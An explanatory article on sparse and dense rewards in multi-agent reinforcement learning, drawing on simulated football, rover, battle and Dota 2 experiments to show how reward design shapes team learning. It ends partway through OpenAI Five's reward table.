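# Sparse and dense rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how they shape team behaviour

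## What are sparse and dense rewards, and what changes when several agents learn at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they all learn at the same time. The designer decides which events earn reward. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as a goal or the end of a match. A dense reward gives some signal at every or nearly every timestep, for instance whenever the ball moves forward. The choice between them can decide whether a team learns to play at all, and it also affects how the team plays.

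### One match, step by step

A simple football game can illustrate the basic terms. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) simulated two-against-two matches in a physics engine. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. A match ends when either team scores or after 45 seconds.

Every 0.05 seconds each player receives an observation, a list of 93 numbers describing its own movement, the ball, the goals and corners, and the other players. It then picks an action, three numbers that set how hard it accelerates forwards or backwards, how hard it turns, and how hard it pushes down to jump. There is no separate kick action, so a player kicks by spinning fast enough to hit the ball with an arm. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one complete match, and a player makes up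 to 900 decisions in 45 seconds.

After each action the player receives a reward, rₜ for timestep t. The return adds these up over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1 on three successive steps, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the goal had come one step sooner, the return would have been 0.9. Discounting therefore favours quick goals, because later goals count for less. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many matches.

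In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain that the discount factor γ can be read as the weight on future rewards or, equivalently, 1 − γ as the chance that the game stops after any given step. They treat γ as part of the task, fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues instead let the training process adjust it, in some runs separately for each kind of reward.

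### Two reward functions for the same match

The simplest reward for this match pays for goals only:

r = +1 if the player's team scores, −1 if it concedes, 0 otherwise

If a team wins the match on the last possible step, each player receives 899 zeros and then +1 or −1. In a goalless match, each player receives 900 zeros. Such rewards are standard in board games. In chess and Go, the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*).

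The alternative keeps the goal reward and adds two small terms at every timestep:

r = goal reward + α₁ · max(0, player's speed towards the ball) + α₂ · (ball's speed towards the opponents' goal)

Both extra terms, weighted by α₁ and α₂, come from Liu and colleagues, who also gave scoring and conceding separate weights. For example, suppose a player runs at 2 metres per second, at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between it and the ball, so it closes in at 1 metre per second. The ball is rolling straight at the opponents' goal at 4 metres per second. With illustrative values of α₁ = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.002, the player earns 0.001 × 1 + 0.002 × 4 = 0.009 on that step, where the goals-only reward would have given it nothing. The first term is cut off at zero, so the player isn't penalised for running away from the ball, but the second term becomes negative when the ball rolls back the other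 way.

Researchers call such additions shaping rewards. They guide learning but are not the team's actual goal, since running at the ball does not in itself win a match. One family, potential-based shaping, has a mathematical guarantee about which policies remain best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pairing of rewards in a two-player fighting game, with a sparse reward of +1 or −1 at the end and a dense one that weighs damage dealt against damage taken and adds a bonus for winning. Changing the weights makes the agent more or less aggressive.

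### How often the reward arrives, and who gets it

Discussions of reward design often conflate how frequently rewards are given (sparse or dense) with who receives them. An individual reward goes only to the agent whose own action or position earned it, while a team reward goes equally to every member, regardless of who caused it. Both individual and team rewards can be sparse or dense.

| | Individual reward | Team reward |
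|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | +1 to the player who scores, nothing to the team-mate | +1 to both team-mates when either scores, −1 to both when they concede |
| **Dense** | At each timestep, a small amount to a player for its own speed towards the ball | At each timestep, a small amount to both team-mates for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal |

Work on simulated football usually starts with a sparse team reward. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the long-running RoboCup 2D football simulator to modern learning software, and its basic reward gives every player under the learner's control +1 for a goal, −1 for conceding and 0 otherwise. Google Research Football, another widely used simulator, offers both sparse and dense rewards. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sparse option in its experiments,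 with the same +1 and −1.

A foraging game in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues is a clearer example of sparse individual reward. Robots collect items on a grid, and some items need several robots at once. In the textbook's version, only the robots that take part in a collection receive a reward. Each robot then has a reason to reach items before the others do, but it still needs partners for the items it can't collect alone.

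Some rewards do not fit neatly into one category. Liu and colleagues describe their shaping rewards as individual, but the term for the ball's speed depends only on the ball, so both team-mates get the same raw value whoever kicked it. Rewards can also fall between sparse and dense. Qin and colleagues offer an extra team reward, MaxEPV, which divides the pitch into a grid and values each cell by how promising it is to have the ball there. The team earns reward when the ball reaches a more valuable cell than any so far in the episode, provided one of its players is close enough to kick it. This happens far more often than a goal, but most timesteps still bring no reward. In their eleven-a-side game, the total from MaxEPV cannot exceed about 0.57 per episode, a little over half the reward for one goal.

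### What several learners add

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out what this leaves out: other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using a model from game theory instead, the Markov game, which other authors call a stochastic game. It consists of:

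- n agents, and a set S of states (for football, the position and velocity of every player and the ball);
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a probability distribution over starting states.

At each timestep all the agents act at once, their joint action moves the game to a new state, and each agent i receives its own reward. In football the agents usually see only part of the state, so each acts on its own observations. Agent i tries to maximise its own expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ]. This has the same form as the single-agent goal, except that the expectation depends on every agent's policy.

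The consequences show up if one writes out the game from a single player's side. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of all the other agents and π₋ᵢ for their policies. If everyone sees the full state, the chance that agent i's action leads to s′ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summing over all a₋ᵢ

The rules of the game, T, stay fixed, but the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, change as those agents learn. Suppose a shot from a certain spot goes in 90% of the time against an open goal and 10% of the time against a guarded one. If the opponents guard the goal 20% of the time, the shot succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Once they have learned to guard it 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.26. What the shooter learned about shooting from there is now wrong, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed. Team-mates cause the same problem when they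 change their policies, since a pass to the left is only worth making while somebody runs to the left. This problem is called non-stationarity.

Each added agent also multiplies the number of joint actions. In the foraging game, three robots with six actions each give a single controller 6³ = 216 combinations to choose from. Google Research Football gives each player 19 actions, so a full team of eleven would have 19¹¹ combinations, more than 100 trillion. If every player has its own policy, each policy chooses only from that player's actions, but the separate learners then have to coordinate.

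Credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward, also changes when several agents learn at once. A lone agent has to work out which of its own past actions mattered, but a team also has to work out which agent took them. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) notes that a single outcome at the end of an episode must guide many agents' earlier actions. In the two-against-two match, credit for one goal may have to be divided among as many as 1,800 decisions by the scoring side, some good, many irrelevant and a few probably harmful.

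### Cooperation, competition and equilibrium

In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive setting, their interests are opposed, which with two players usually means a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. Settings in between are mixed. Liu and colleagues class football as mixed because each player has both team-mates and opponents.

The reward function helps determine which kind of game the agents are playing. Under the goals-only reward, a goal gives two players +1 and two players −1, so the total is zero. When a reward for approaching the ball is added, the opposing teams can both gain reward at once for something that doesn't affect who wins. If all four players run straight at a stationary ball at 2 metres per second, each receives 0.002 with the illustrative weight above, and the total is 0.008.

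Competitive agents need opponents. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the agents themselves. Population-based training trains many agents at once, and weak agents copy strong ones, with small random changes to settings such as the weight on each reward. Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents and drew four at random for each match. An agent could copy a stronger one when its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47%.

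An agent that beats one opponent can still lose every game to another trained to exploit it, as Littman showed in an early football experiment. Two players on a grid of 20 squares tried to carry a ball into each other's goal, with one point for scoring and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent using Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, trained against an identical learner and then won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of those games. Q-learning settles on one fixed action in each situation, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. A variant that planned for the worst case, and so mixed its actions at random, still won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger.

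That test is based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Writing Uᵢ for agent i's expected return, the condition is Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still give the agents poor returns. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two agents who each earn 10 if they choose the same option and 0 if they differ. If, say, a passer and a runner are choosing left or right, both going left is an equilibrium, and so is both going right. Each tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, even though it earns them an average of only 5, because neither can do better while the other is tossing a coin.

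### Why football

Football combines most of these difficulties in one familiar game. Players see only part of the pitch, they have both teammates and opponents, and good play depends on sequences of actions by several players. The true reward is also unusually easy to tell apart from its substitutes. It comes from goals, which are rare, whereas the simulator provides the ball's position and speed at every timestep, so a designer can reward those with a line or two of code.

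*Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) lists moving towards the ball and possessing it as typical examples of this denser feedback in robot soccer, but argues that rewarding a team for getting closer to the goal does not teach it to pass, create space or defend. The full eleven-a-side game also remains difficult. After 30 million training steps, two standard multi-agent algorithms that Qin and colleagues tested still lost to a scripted team by more than 12 goals on average.

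## Why is it hard for a team to learn from goals alone?

A team rewarded only for goals has to score before it can learn which actions lead to goals, because until then the learning algorithm gets almost no useful feedback. Its policies are close to random at the start of training, so its first goals have to come by luck.

### Waiting for the first goal

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, points out that a goal can require a long run of consecutive events, since the attackers have to get through a defence and then beat a goalkeeper. As a rough illustration, suppose an attack needs eight suitable decisions in a row, and a player acting at random makes a suitable one a quarter of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.25⁸, or about once in 65,000 attempts. If it needs ten decisions, it succeeds about once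 in a million attempts.

Failed attempts teach the team very little. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, make an action more likely when the return that followed it was better than expected:

change in policy ∝ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, b(sₜ) is the learner's prediction of that return, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. In a goalless match, every Gₜ is 0. If the team has never seen a goal, its prediction also settles at 0, so Gₜ − b(sₜ) is 0 and the policy doesn't change, whether the action was a clever pass or an aimless run.

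An untrained team playing a competent opponent does receive some reward, but nearly all of it is the −1 for conceding a goal. Kurach and colleagues trained three standard algorithms in eleven-a-side matches with the goals-only reward. The learner controlled one player at a time while a scripted program moved the team-mates, which is easier than training a whole team. The numbers below are average goal differences against scripted opponents of three strengths.

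| Algorithm | Training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (policy gradient) | 50 million | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| IMPALA (policy gradient) | 20 million | −0.01 | −0.89 | −1.38 |
| IMPALA | 500 million | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| Ape-X DQN (learns the value of each action) | 500 million | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |

A match lasts 3,000 steps, so 20 million steps is roughly 6,700 matches and 500 million is about 167,000. After 6,700 matches, IMPALA could only draw with the easy opponent. After about 167,000, it beat that opponent by five goals but still lost to the medium one. Only DQN outscored the hard opponent, and its margin of 0.27 goals is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.56 between runs.

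### When several agents have to be right at once

The multi-rover task shows more clearly what teamwork adds. Rovers drive around an area containing a few targets, and a target counts only if a required number of rovers, called the coupling factor, observe it at the same time. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) uses a version in which the team reward arrives only at the end of a 50-step episode and partial coordination earns nothing.

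Suppose that an untrained rover is in place at the right moment with probability 0.05, or one episode in 20. If the coupling factor is 1, a lone rover sees a reward often enough to learn from it. If the coupling factor is 3 and the team has three rovers that move independently, all three are in place with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

which is about one episode in 8,000. Each further rover that the target requires makes success 20 times rarer. Spare rovers help a great deal, because any three out of six will do. The table applies the same 0.05 to team sizes that Aydeniz and colleagues tested.

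| Coupling factor | Team with no spare rovers | Team with twice as many as needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 episode in 8,000 | 1 in about 450 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in about 2,700 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in about 15,700 |

Their learner collected 1,200 steps, or 24 episodes, before each policy update. At one success in 8,000 episodes, the team would receive a reward about once every 333 updates. This estimate crudely assumes that the rovers move independently, although rovers that start side by side with similar policies may wander to the same place together. Still, the assumption would have to be very wrong for the team to succeed often at the larger couplings.

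Progress by a single rover also rarely earns a reward. If one of the three learned to reach the target every time, the team's chance of success would rise to 0.05², or one episode in 400. But that rover would have almost no reward to learn from, because in nearly every episode it would sit at the target alone and receive zero. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) describes an easier version of the task, in which each rover gets a small reward of its own for coming near a target. Even there, a rover receives nothing while it is out of range of every target.

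The experiments by Aydeniz and colleagues fit this arithmetic. With one target and no spare rovers, they gave each rover a bonus for observations that were new to it. The rovers clustered in the same areas and failed to observe the target. With two targets and twice as many rovers as needed, the same bonus produced moderate results. Both the number of targets and the number of rovers changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

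Football has a milder form of the problem. Kurach and colleagues trained a policy on a short attack by three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, and varied how many of the three it controlled. After 5 million steps, its average score was 0.38 with one player, 0.17 with two and 0.26 with three, where 1 means a goal every time. After 50 million steps, the scores were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.86, so controlling one player had gone from the best option to the worst. The early scores vary a lot between runs, so the evidence that controlling more players slows learning at first is weaker than the evidence that it helps later.

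### First-order and second-order sparsity

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sparse rewards pose a different kind of problem for a team than for a lone agent. A lone agent has difficulty assigning credit over time, which they call first-order sparsity. A team's algorithm has to divide the reward among the agents before it can spread each share over time, which they call second-order sparsity. An error in the division carries over into the second step. For example, if an idle player receives credit for a goal, the algorithm will reinforce that player's idle actions.

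Fu and colleagues give no formula for either kind of reward, so the distinction is qualitative. Their interception task illustrates it. Fifteen agents defend six landmarks from five invaders. One agent pushing an invader cannot slow it, two can balance its force, and three are needed to turn it round. The team receives +1 if every landmark survives to the end and −1 otherwise.

To push back all five invaders at once, the team has to split into exactly five groups of three. Suppose every agent had already learned to pick an invader at random and stay with it. The chance of an exact split would still be only

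15! / (3!)⁵ / 5¹⁵ ≈ 0.0055

or about one episode in 180, and untrained agents are much further from success than that. In training, the team saw little except the −1 penalty for roughly the first 100,000 episodes. It then escaped within 200,000, but with considerable help: Fu and colleagues had supplied ready-made group commands such as "head for an invader and attach to it", so the policy only had to learn how to form groups and assign them.

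A smaller experiment suggests that dividing the reward among individual agents can speed up learning. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes a task with two agents on a line of 13 positions with one coin. The team earned 0.25 when one agent reached the coin and 1 when both reached it together, but it received the total only after 200 steps. When the algorithm spread this total only over time, the agents spent the middle of training collecting coins separately, each in its own half. When it also divided the total between the agents, they tended to move together. Both methods ended with similar behaviour, but the second reached it much faster.

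### Tracing a goal back in time

Even after a goal, the learner has to work out which earlier actions helped. She et al. note that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their coin game, an agent can only go left or right at each step, but over 200 steps that allows 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, a number with 61 digits.

The discount factor γ limits how far back the credit reaches. If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step for ever, its return would be

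1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Researchers call this number the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that still matter to the learner. For IMPALA with the goals-only reward, Kurach and colleagues settled on γ = 0.993, which gives 1 / 0.007 ≈ 143 steps. Their simulator runs ten steps a second, so the horizon covers about 14 seconds of a five-minute, 3,000-step match.

The credit an action gets for a goal shrinks gradually with the time between them. An action 14 seconds before a goal gets 0.993¹⁴³ ≈ 0.37 of the credit, while one a minute before gets 0.993⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.015. A decision at kick-off gets less than a billionth of the credit for a goal at the final whistle. The learner can therefore connect a goal with the shot or last pass much more easily than with the tackle that won the ball a minute earlier.

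A larger γ gives earlier actions more credit for a goal. At 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and an action a minute before the goal gets 0.55 of the credit. But the return for each action also includes everything else that happens in those 100 seconds, such as other players' mistakes and goals at the other end. The learner needs more matches to average out this noise. In the goals-only runs, the best settings Kurach and colleagues found had γ = 0.993 for IMPALA, 0.997 for PPO and 0.999 for DQN, so even one game seems to have no single right horizon.

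### Why teams settle for safe play

So far, a failed attempt has carried no penalty. In football, a failed attack can also let the other side score, which changes what the players learn. Consider a passer and a runner who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to attack on the left, attack on the right, or hold their position. Both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Runner goes left | Runner holds | Runner goes right |
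|---|---|---|---|
| **Passer goes left** | 10 | 0 | −12 |
| **Passer holds** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Passer goes right** | −12 | 0 | 10 |

The best outcomes are the two worth 10. But early in training the runner picks each option a third of the time, and the passer learns from the average:

- Going left earns (10 + 0 − 12) / 3 ≈ −0.67, and so does going right.
- Holding earns (0 + 2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

The passer therefore learns to hold, and so does the runner, who faces the same averages. Once both hold, each receives 2, and either would drop to 0 by attacking alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it gives them only a fifth of the reward of the best one. If a mismatch carried no penalty, going left would average 3.33 and the players would have good reason to keep attacking.

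Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains that agents learning in isolation undervalue the best joint actions and favour worse ones. The passer's estimate for "go left" is correct as an average over what the runner currently does, but it's a poor guide to what the pair could achieve. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to 2006 work by Panait and colleagues and attributes the problem to punishment for other agents' miscoordination.

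The matrix is modelled on a standard test called the Penalty Game, with illustrative numbers. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several network designs on that game, and all of them estimated the values of the two best joint actions inaccurately. Agents miscoordinate far more often than they coordinate, so the networks fitted the common penalties better than the rare successes. Policy-gradient methods also have trouble because they improve a policy by small local changes. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that this can lead them to the worse equilibrium in cooperative games with continuous actions.

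Agents that can see each other may avoid settling on a worse joint policy. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) built a similar payoff structure into a grid world where two firemen have to coordinate to put out a fire. In one layout, the firemen could observe each other during the moves that decided the outcome, and independent learners mostly found the better joint policy. A footballer can likewise wait for a team-mate to start running before passing, so a payoff matrix in which players choose simultaneously probably overstates how hard it is to learn to coordinate in football.

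In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained five-a-side teams with the goals-only reward against the simulator's scripted opponent. The teams consistently learned to keep the ball without moving forward or attacking. Song and colleagues suggest two likely causes: the teams rarely scored, and they conceded goals early in training. Suppose an untrained team's attack scores 2% of the time and leads to a goal against it 5% of the time. An attack is then worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 on average, while keeping the ball is worth about 0. The team therefore learns to stop attacking before it has practised enough for its attacks to gain more goals than they lose.

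This may not be relative overgeneralisation, since a single player facing the same odds would also stop attacking. Song and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. They found the problem less severe in eleven-a-side games, and they attribute this to the larger number of controllable players, which makes the team more likely to score. That seems to conflict with the rule that extra agents make exploration harder, but the rover table suggests that the rule applies when a task needs all the agents at once, and that extra agents help when any few of them will do.

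### Battle tasks with a penalty before the reward

*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) is a battle simulator that includes two tasks in which agents have to accept a steady loss before they can gain anything. Each unit sees a fan-shaped area in front of it and can move in four directions, turn left or right, or attack. An attack works only if an enemy is in the strip directly ahead at that moment, so units have to get both their position and direction right.

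Every unit on a side receives the same reward:

rₜ = change in (own side's average health − enemy's average health)

Health is measured as a fraction of its maximum. A win adds +1 at the end and a loss adds −1. Positive rewards are very hard to get in the two exploration tasks, even though the formula looks dense because it can give a reward at any timestep. A single enemy stands still and shoots at anything within range. Units receive no reward outside that range, and when they enter it they lose health, so the reward stays negative until one of them lands a hit.

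If one unit in a team of two loses a fifth of its health, the team immediately receives a reward of −0.1. Staying out of range is also penalised, because Lee and colleagues count a match that times out with equal health as a loss, a rule they added to discourage evasion. But with their discount factor of 0.99, a loss 500 steps away counts for only about 0.007 of its full value, so keeping away looks much better to a team that has never landed a hit. This is worse than receiving no signal, because the agents learn to avoid the only place where they could win.

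The "encirclement" task is moderately easier than "pingpong" because units can approach the enemy from several angles, including its blind spots. In "pingpong", the enemy's position leaves few routes.

Lee and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and compared two ways of making them explore. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. They tested it at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The second was a novelty bonus called random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network that is random and never changes. The team receives the prediction error as extra reward, and this error is larger in situations the first network has rarely seen.

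In pingpong, the novelty bonus gave the better results. Teams that had it reached meaningful win rates after about 15 million steps and then moved towards the best strategy. In encirclement, it produced faster early progress, but results varied widely between runs, and an entropy bonus of 0.01 reached comparable win rates after about 20 million steps. When Lee and colleagues varied both bonuses together, average returns rose with a stronger novelty bonus and fell with a stronger entropy bonus, most clearly in encirclement. This fall is slightly at odds with the good result for 0.01 in the same task. Moderate randomness may be able to substitute for a novelty bonus on the easier task but hinder teams that already have the bonus.

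The likely reason is that a unit acting at random rarely keeps moving toward the enemy. If it steps at random in four directions, it is typically only about ten paces from where it started after 100 steps, and it may be under fire the whole time. Even if it gets close, it must still face the enemy and strike, which a very random policy does badly. A novelty bonus rewards the team for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can offset the penalty the team receives as it approaches. Both results come from one simulator, and Lee and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly illustrative.

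### What makes sparse reward easier

A team learns more easily from goals when its opponent is evenly matched. If it wins half its matches, 100 matches give it about 50 wins to compare with 50 losses. If it wins 1% of them, it gets about one win, which is too few to tell what it did differently. Self-play keeps opponents close to the learner's level as both improve, whereas the scripted opponents that Kurach and colleagues used stayed equally strong throughout training. Song and colleagues expect teams trained against much stronger opponents to have the same trouble as their cautious five-a-side teams.

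Self-play cannot help if neither team can score. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by training in two phases. They first used extra rewards to produce several competent teams with different styles. They then improved these teams in a league of opponents with the goals-only reward, because they wanted nothing except winning to constrain the play. By then the teams scored often enough to learn from goals alone.

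Short episodes reduce the delay between an action and its reward. All but one of the simulator's practice scenarios last at most 400 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. With a discount factor of γ = 0.993, a goal on the last step of a 400-step episode still contributes about 6% of its value to the return for the first action. Most of these scenarios also end as soon as the attackers lose the ball, so the team can practise attacking without conceding on the counter-attack.

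Starting near the goal removes the early steps needed to score, and designers can move the start further back as the team improves. Distance seems to matter less than opposition, though. In the practice scenarios that Kurach and colleagues tested, PPO and IMPALA learned to score into an empty goal within 1 million steps, even when the player started in the middle of the pitch. With a goalkeeper or defenders, progress took between 5 and 50 million steps. The hardest scenario was the corner kick, which starts close to the goal but against a full team that can also score.

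## How much does dense reward help when the two are compared directly?

A fair comparison means training the same algorithm on the same task with each reward, then counting goals or wins. Reward totals are not a useful measure, because a team can collect plenty of dense reward without ever scoring. The best-known comparisons date from 2019 to 2021, and most of them found that dense reward made learning much faster. In later work, however, teams that learned from goals alone have beaten the strongest scripted opponent in Google Research Football.

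### Checkpoints on the way to goal

Google Research Football comes with two reward functions. SCORING is the goals-only reward of +1 and −1, and CHECKPOINT adds a bonus for bringing the ball towards the opponents' goal. Kurach and colleagues divided the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from the goal. The team earns +0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in each region. If it scores before it has visited all ten, it receives the rest of the bonus with the goal, so a team that scores from long range still gets the full bonus.

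A team that takes the ball through six regions and then loses it earns 0.6. If it instead shoots from the sixth region and scores, it earns 0.6 on the way, 0.4 for the regions it skipped and 1 for the goal, or 2 in total. A second goal in the same match earns only 1, because the bonus has run out until the next match. The extra reward therefore helps the team find its first goal of the match.

The table gives average goal differences over five training runs. The first number in each cell is for the goals-only reward, and the second is for the reward with checkpoints.

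| Algorithm | Training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 million | 0.05 → 6.23 | −0.74 → 0.38 | −1.32 → −1.25 |
| PPO | 50 million | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA | 20 million | −0.01 → −1.00 | −0.89 → −1.86 | −1.38 → −2.24 |
| IMPALA | 500 million | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN | 20 million | −1.17 → −1.15 | −1.63 → −2.04 | −2.12 → −2.22 |
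| Ape-X DQN | 500 million | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

PPO gained the most from checkpoints. After 50 million steps, it could only draw with the easy opponent when trained on the goals-only reward, but it won by almost nine goals when trained with checkpoints. IMPALA needed 500 million steps to benefit, but then it improved at every difficulty level. Against the hard opponent, it went from losing by 0.47 goals to winning by 3.15. DQN changed much less. Its gain of 0.93 goals against the hard opponent is probably real, given the spread between runs, but it is only about a quarter of IMPALA's, and DQN did slightly worse with checkpoints against the easy opponent.

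Oddly, the checkpoints made IMPALA worse against all three opponents after 20 million steps. The tuning may explain this. For each algorithm and each reward, Kurach and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings against the easy opponent and kept the best. They judged IMPALA's combinations after 500 million steps, so they did not select for fast early learning. The best settings for checkpoints had an entropy bonus about 170 times larger than the best settings for goals only. More random play early on could easily make the team a goal worse per match.

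Tuning the settings separately for each reward makes the comparison fair, since settings that work well with one may work very badly with the other. But each cell then compares runs that can differ in settings as well as reward, so some of the difference in results may come from the settings.

A bigger limitation is that the learner controls only one player at a time. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), this is the player with the ball when attacking and the player nearest the ball when defending. The experiment therefore shows that dense reward can help a single learner find the goal in a team game, but it doesn't test whether the same reward helps eleven learners coordinate.

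In the simulator's short practice scenarios, the two rewards gave only slightly different results. Most of these scenarios start with an attack already under way, so this fits the idea that checkpoints mainly help a team reach its first goals. The comparison is slightly less reliable, though, because the PPO runs with checkpoints used an older version of the simulator.

### Two-against-two football in three stages

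Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, did train several players at once. They used the two-against-two game that Liu and colleagues had built, without the jumping. Their sparse reward was the usual goals-only one. Their dense reward depends on how far the player has got:

- before the player first reaches the ball: r = −Δd − 0.1
- on the step when it first reaches the ball: r = β − 0.1
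- on later steps: r = 1.2 · (ΔD_own − ΔD_opp) − Δd − 0.1
- when a goal ends the match: r = +α for the scoring side and −α for the other

Here d is the player's distance from the ball, and D_own and D_opp are the ball's distances from the player's own goal and the opponents' goal. The symbol Δ means the change since the previous step, and all distances are scaled between 0 and 1. The constant α is a tenth of the maximum number of steps in a match, and β is a tenth of α.

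Under these definitions, the reward for moving the ball forward is surprisingly the smallest part of the total reward. In a match of at most 600 steps (30 seconds at the simulator's usual rate), a goal is worth 60, first reaching the ball is worth 6, and carrying the ball from one goal to the other adds at most 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 60 over a goalless match, as much as a goal is worth. Most of the pressure therefore comes from the time penalty, followed by the bonus for reaching the ball.

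The training had three stages. A player first learned to score on an empty pitch, then to beat the best player from the first stage, and finally to play with a team-mate against two players from the second stage. Samtani and colleagues plot the success rates for both rewards as learning curves, and they report that dense reward gave significantly higher rates. The figures they state in numbers are all for dense-reward players:

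| Stage | Opponent | Reported success with dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One player alone | None | The players selected for the next stage scored in every test |
| One against one | Best player from the first stage | The top 5% of saved players won at least 82.5% of the time |
| Two against two | Two players from the second stage | Choosing actions half as often during training raised success by 10% |

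In the second stage, the players also learned from their opponent's recorded experience, which raised success by 20%. This helps in some of the same ways as a dense reward, because a learner that rarely scores can study the moves of a player that can already score.

The comparison has some weak points. The two rewards differed in the size of the goal reward as well as in the added terms. In the 600-step example, a goal was worth 60 under one and 1 under the other. All the opponents in the later stages had trained on dense reward, and the final stage's results were averaged over only three training runs.

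Samtani and colleagues needed just under 40 million steps, while Liu and colleagues needed at least 40 billion. Dense reward can't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also used shaping rewards. The staged training probably matters more. The resulting teamwork was also less explicit than in Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment.

### Dota 2 with and without its shaped rewards

A much larger example is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that each controlled one character, or hero, in the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a map, collect gold and experience to grow stronger, and try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions.

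Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward table that the team wrote at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game. It changed little afterwards. Some of the entries are:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero |
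| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gains it |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

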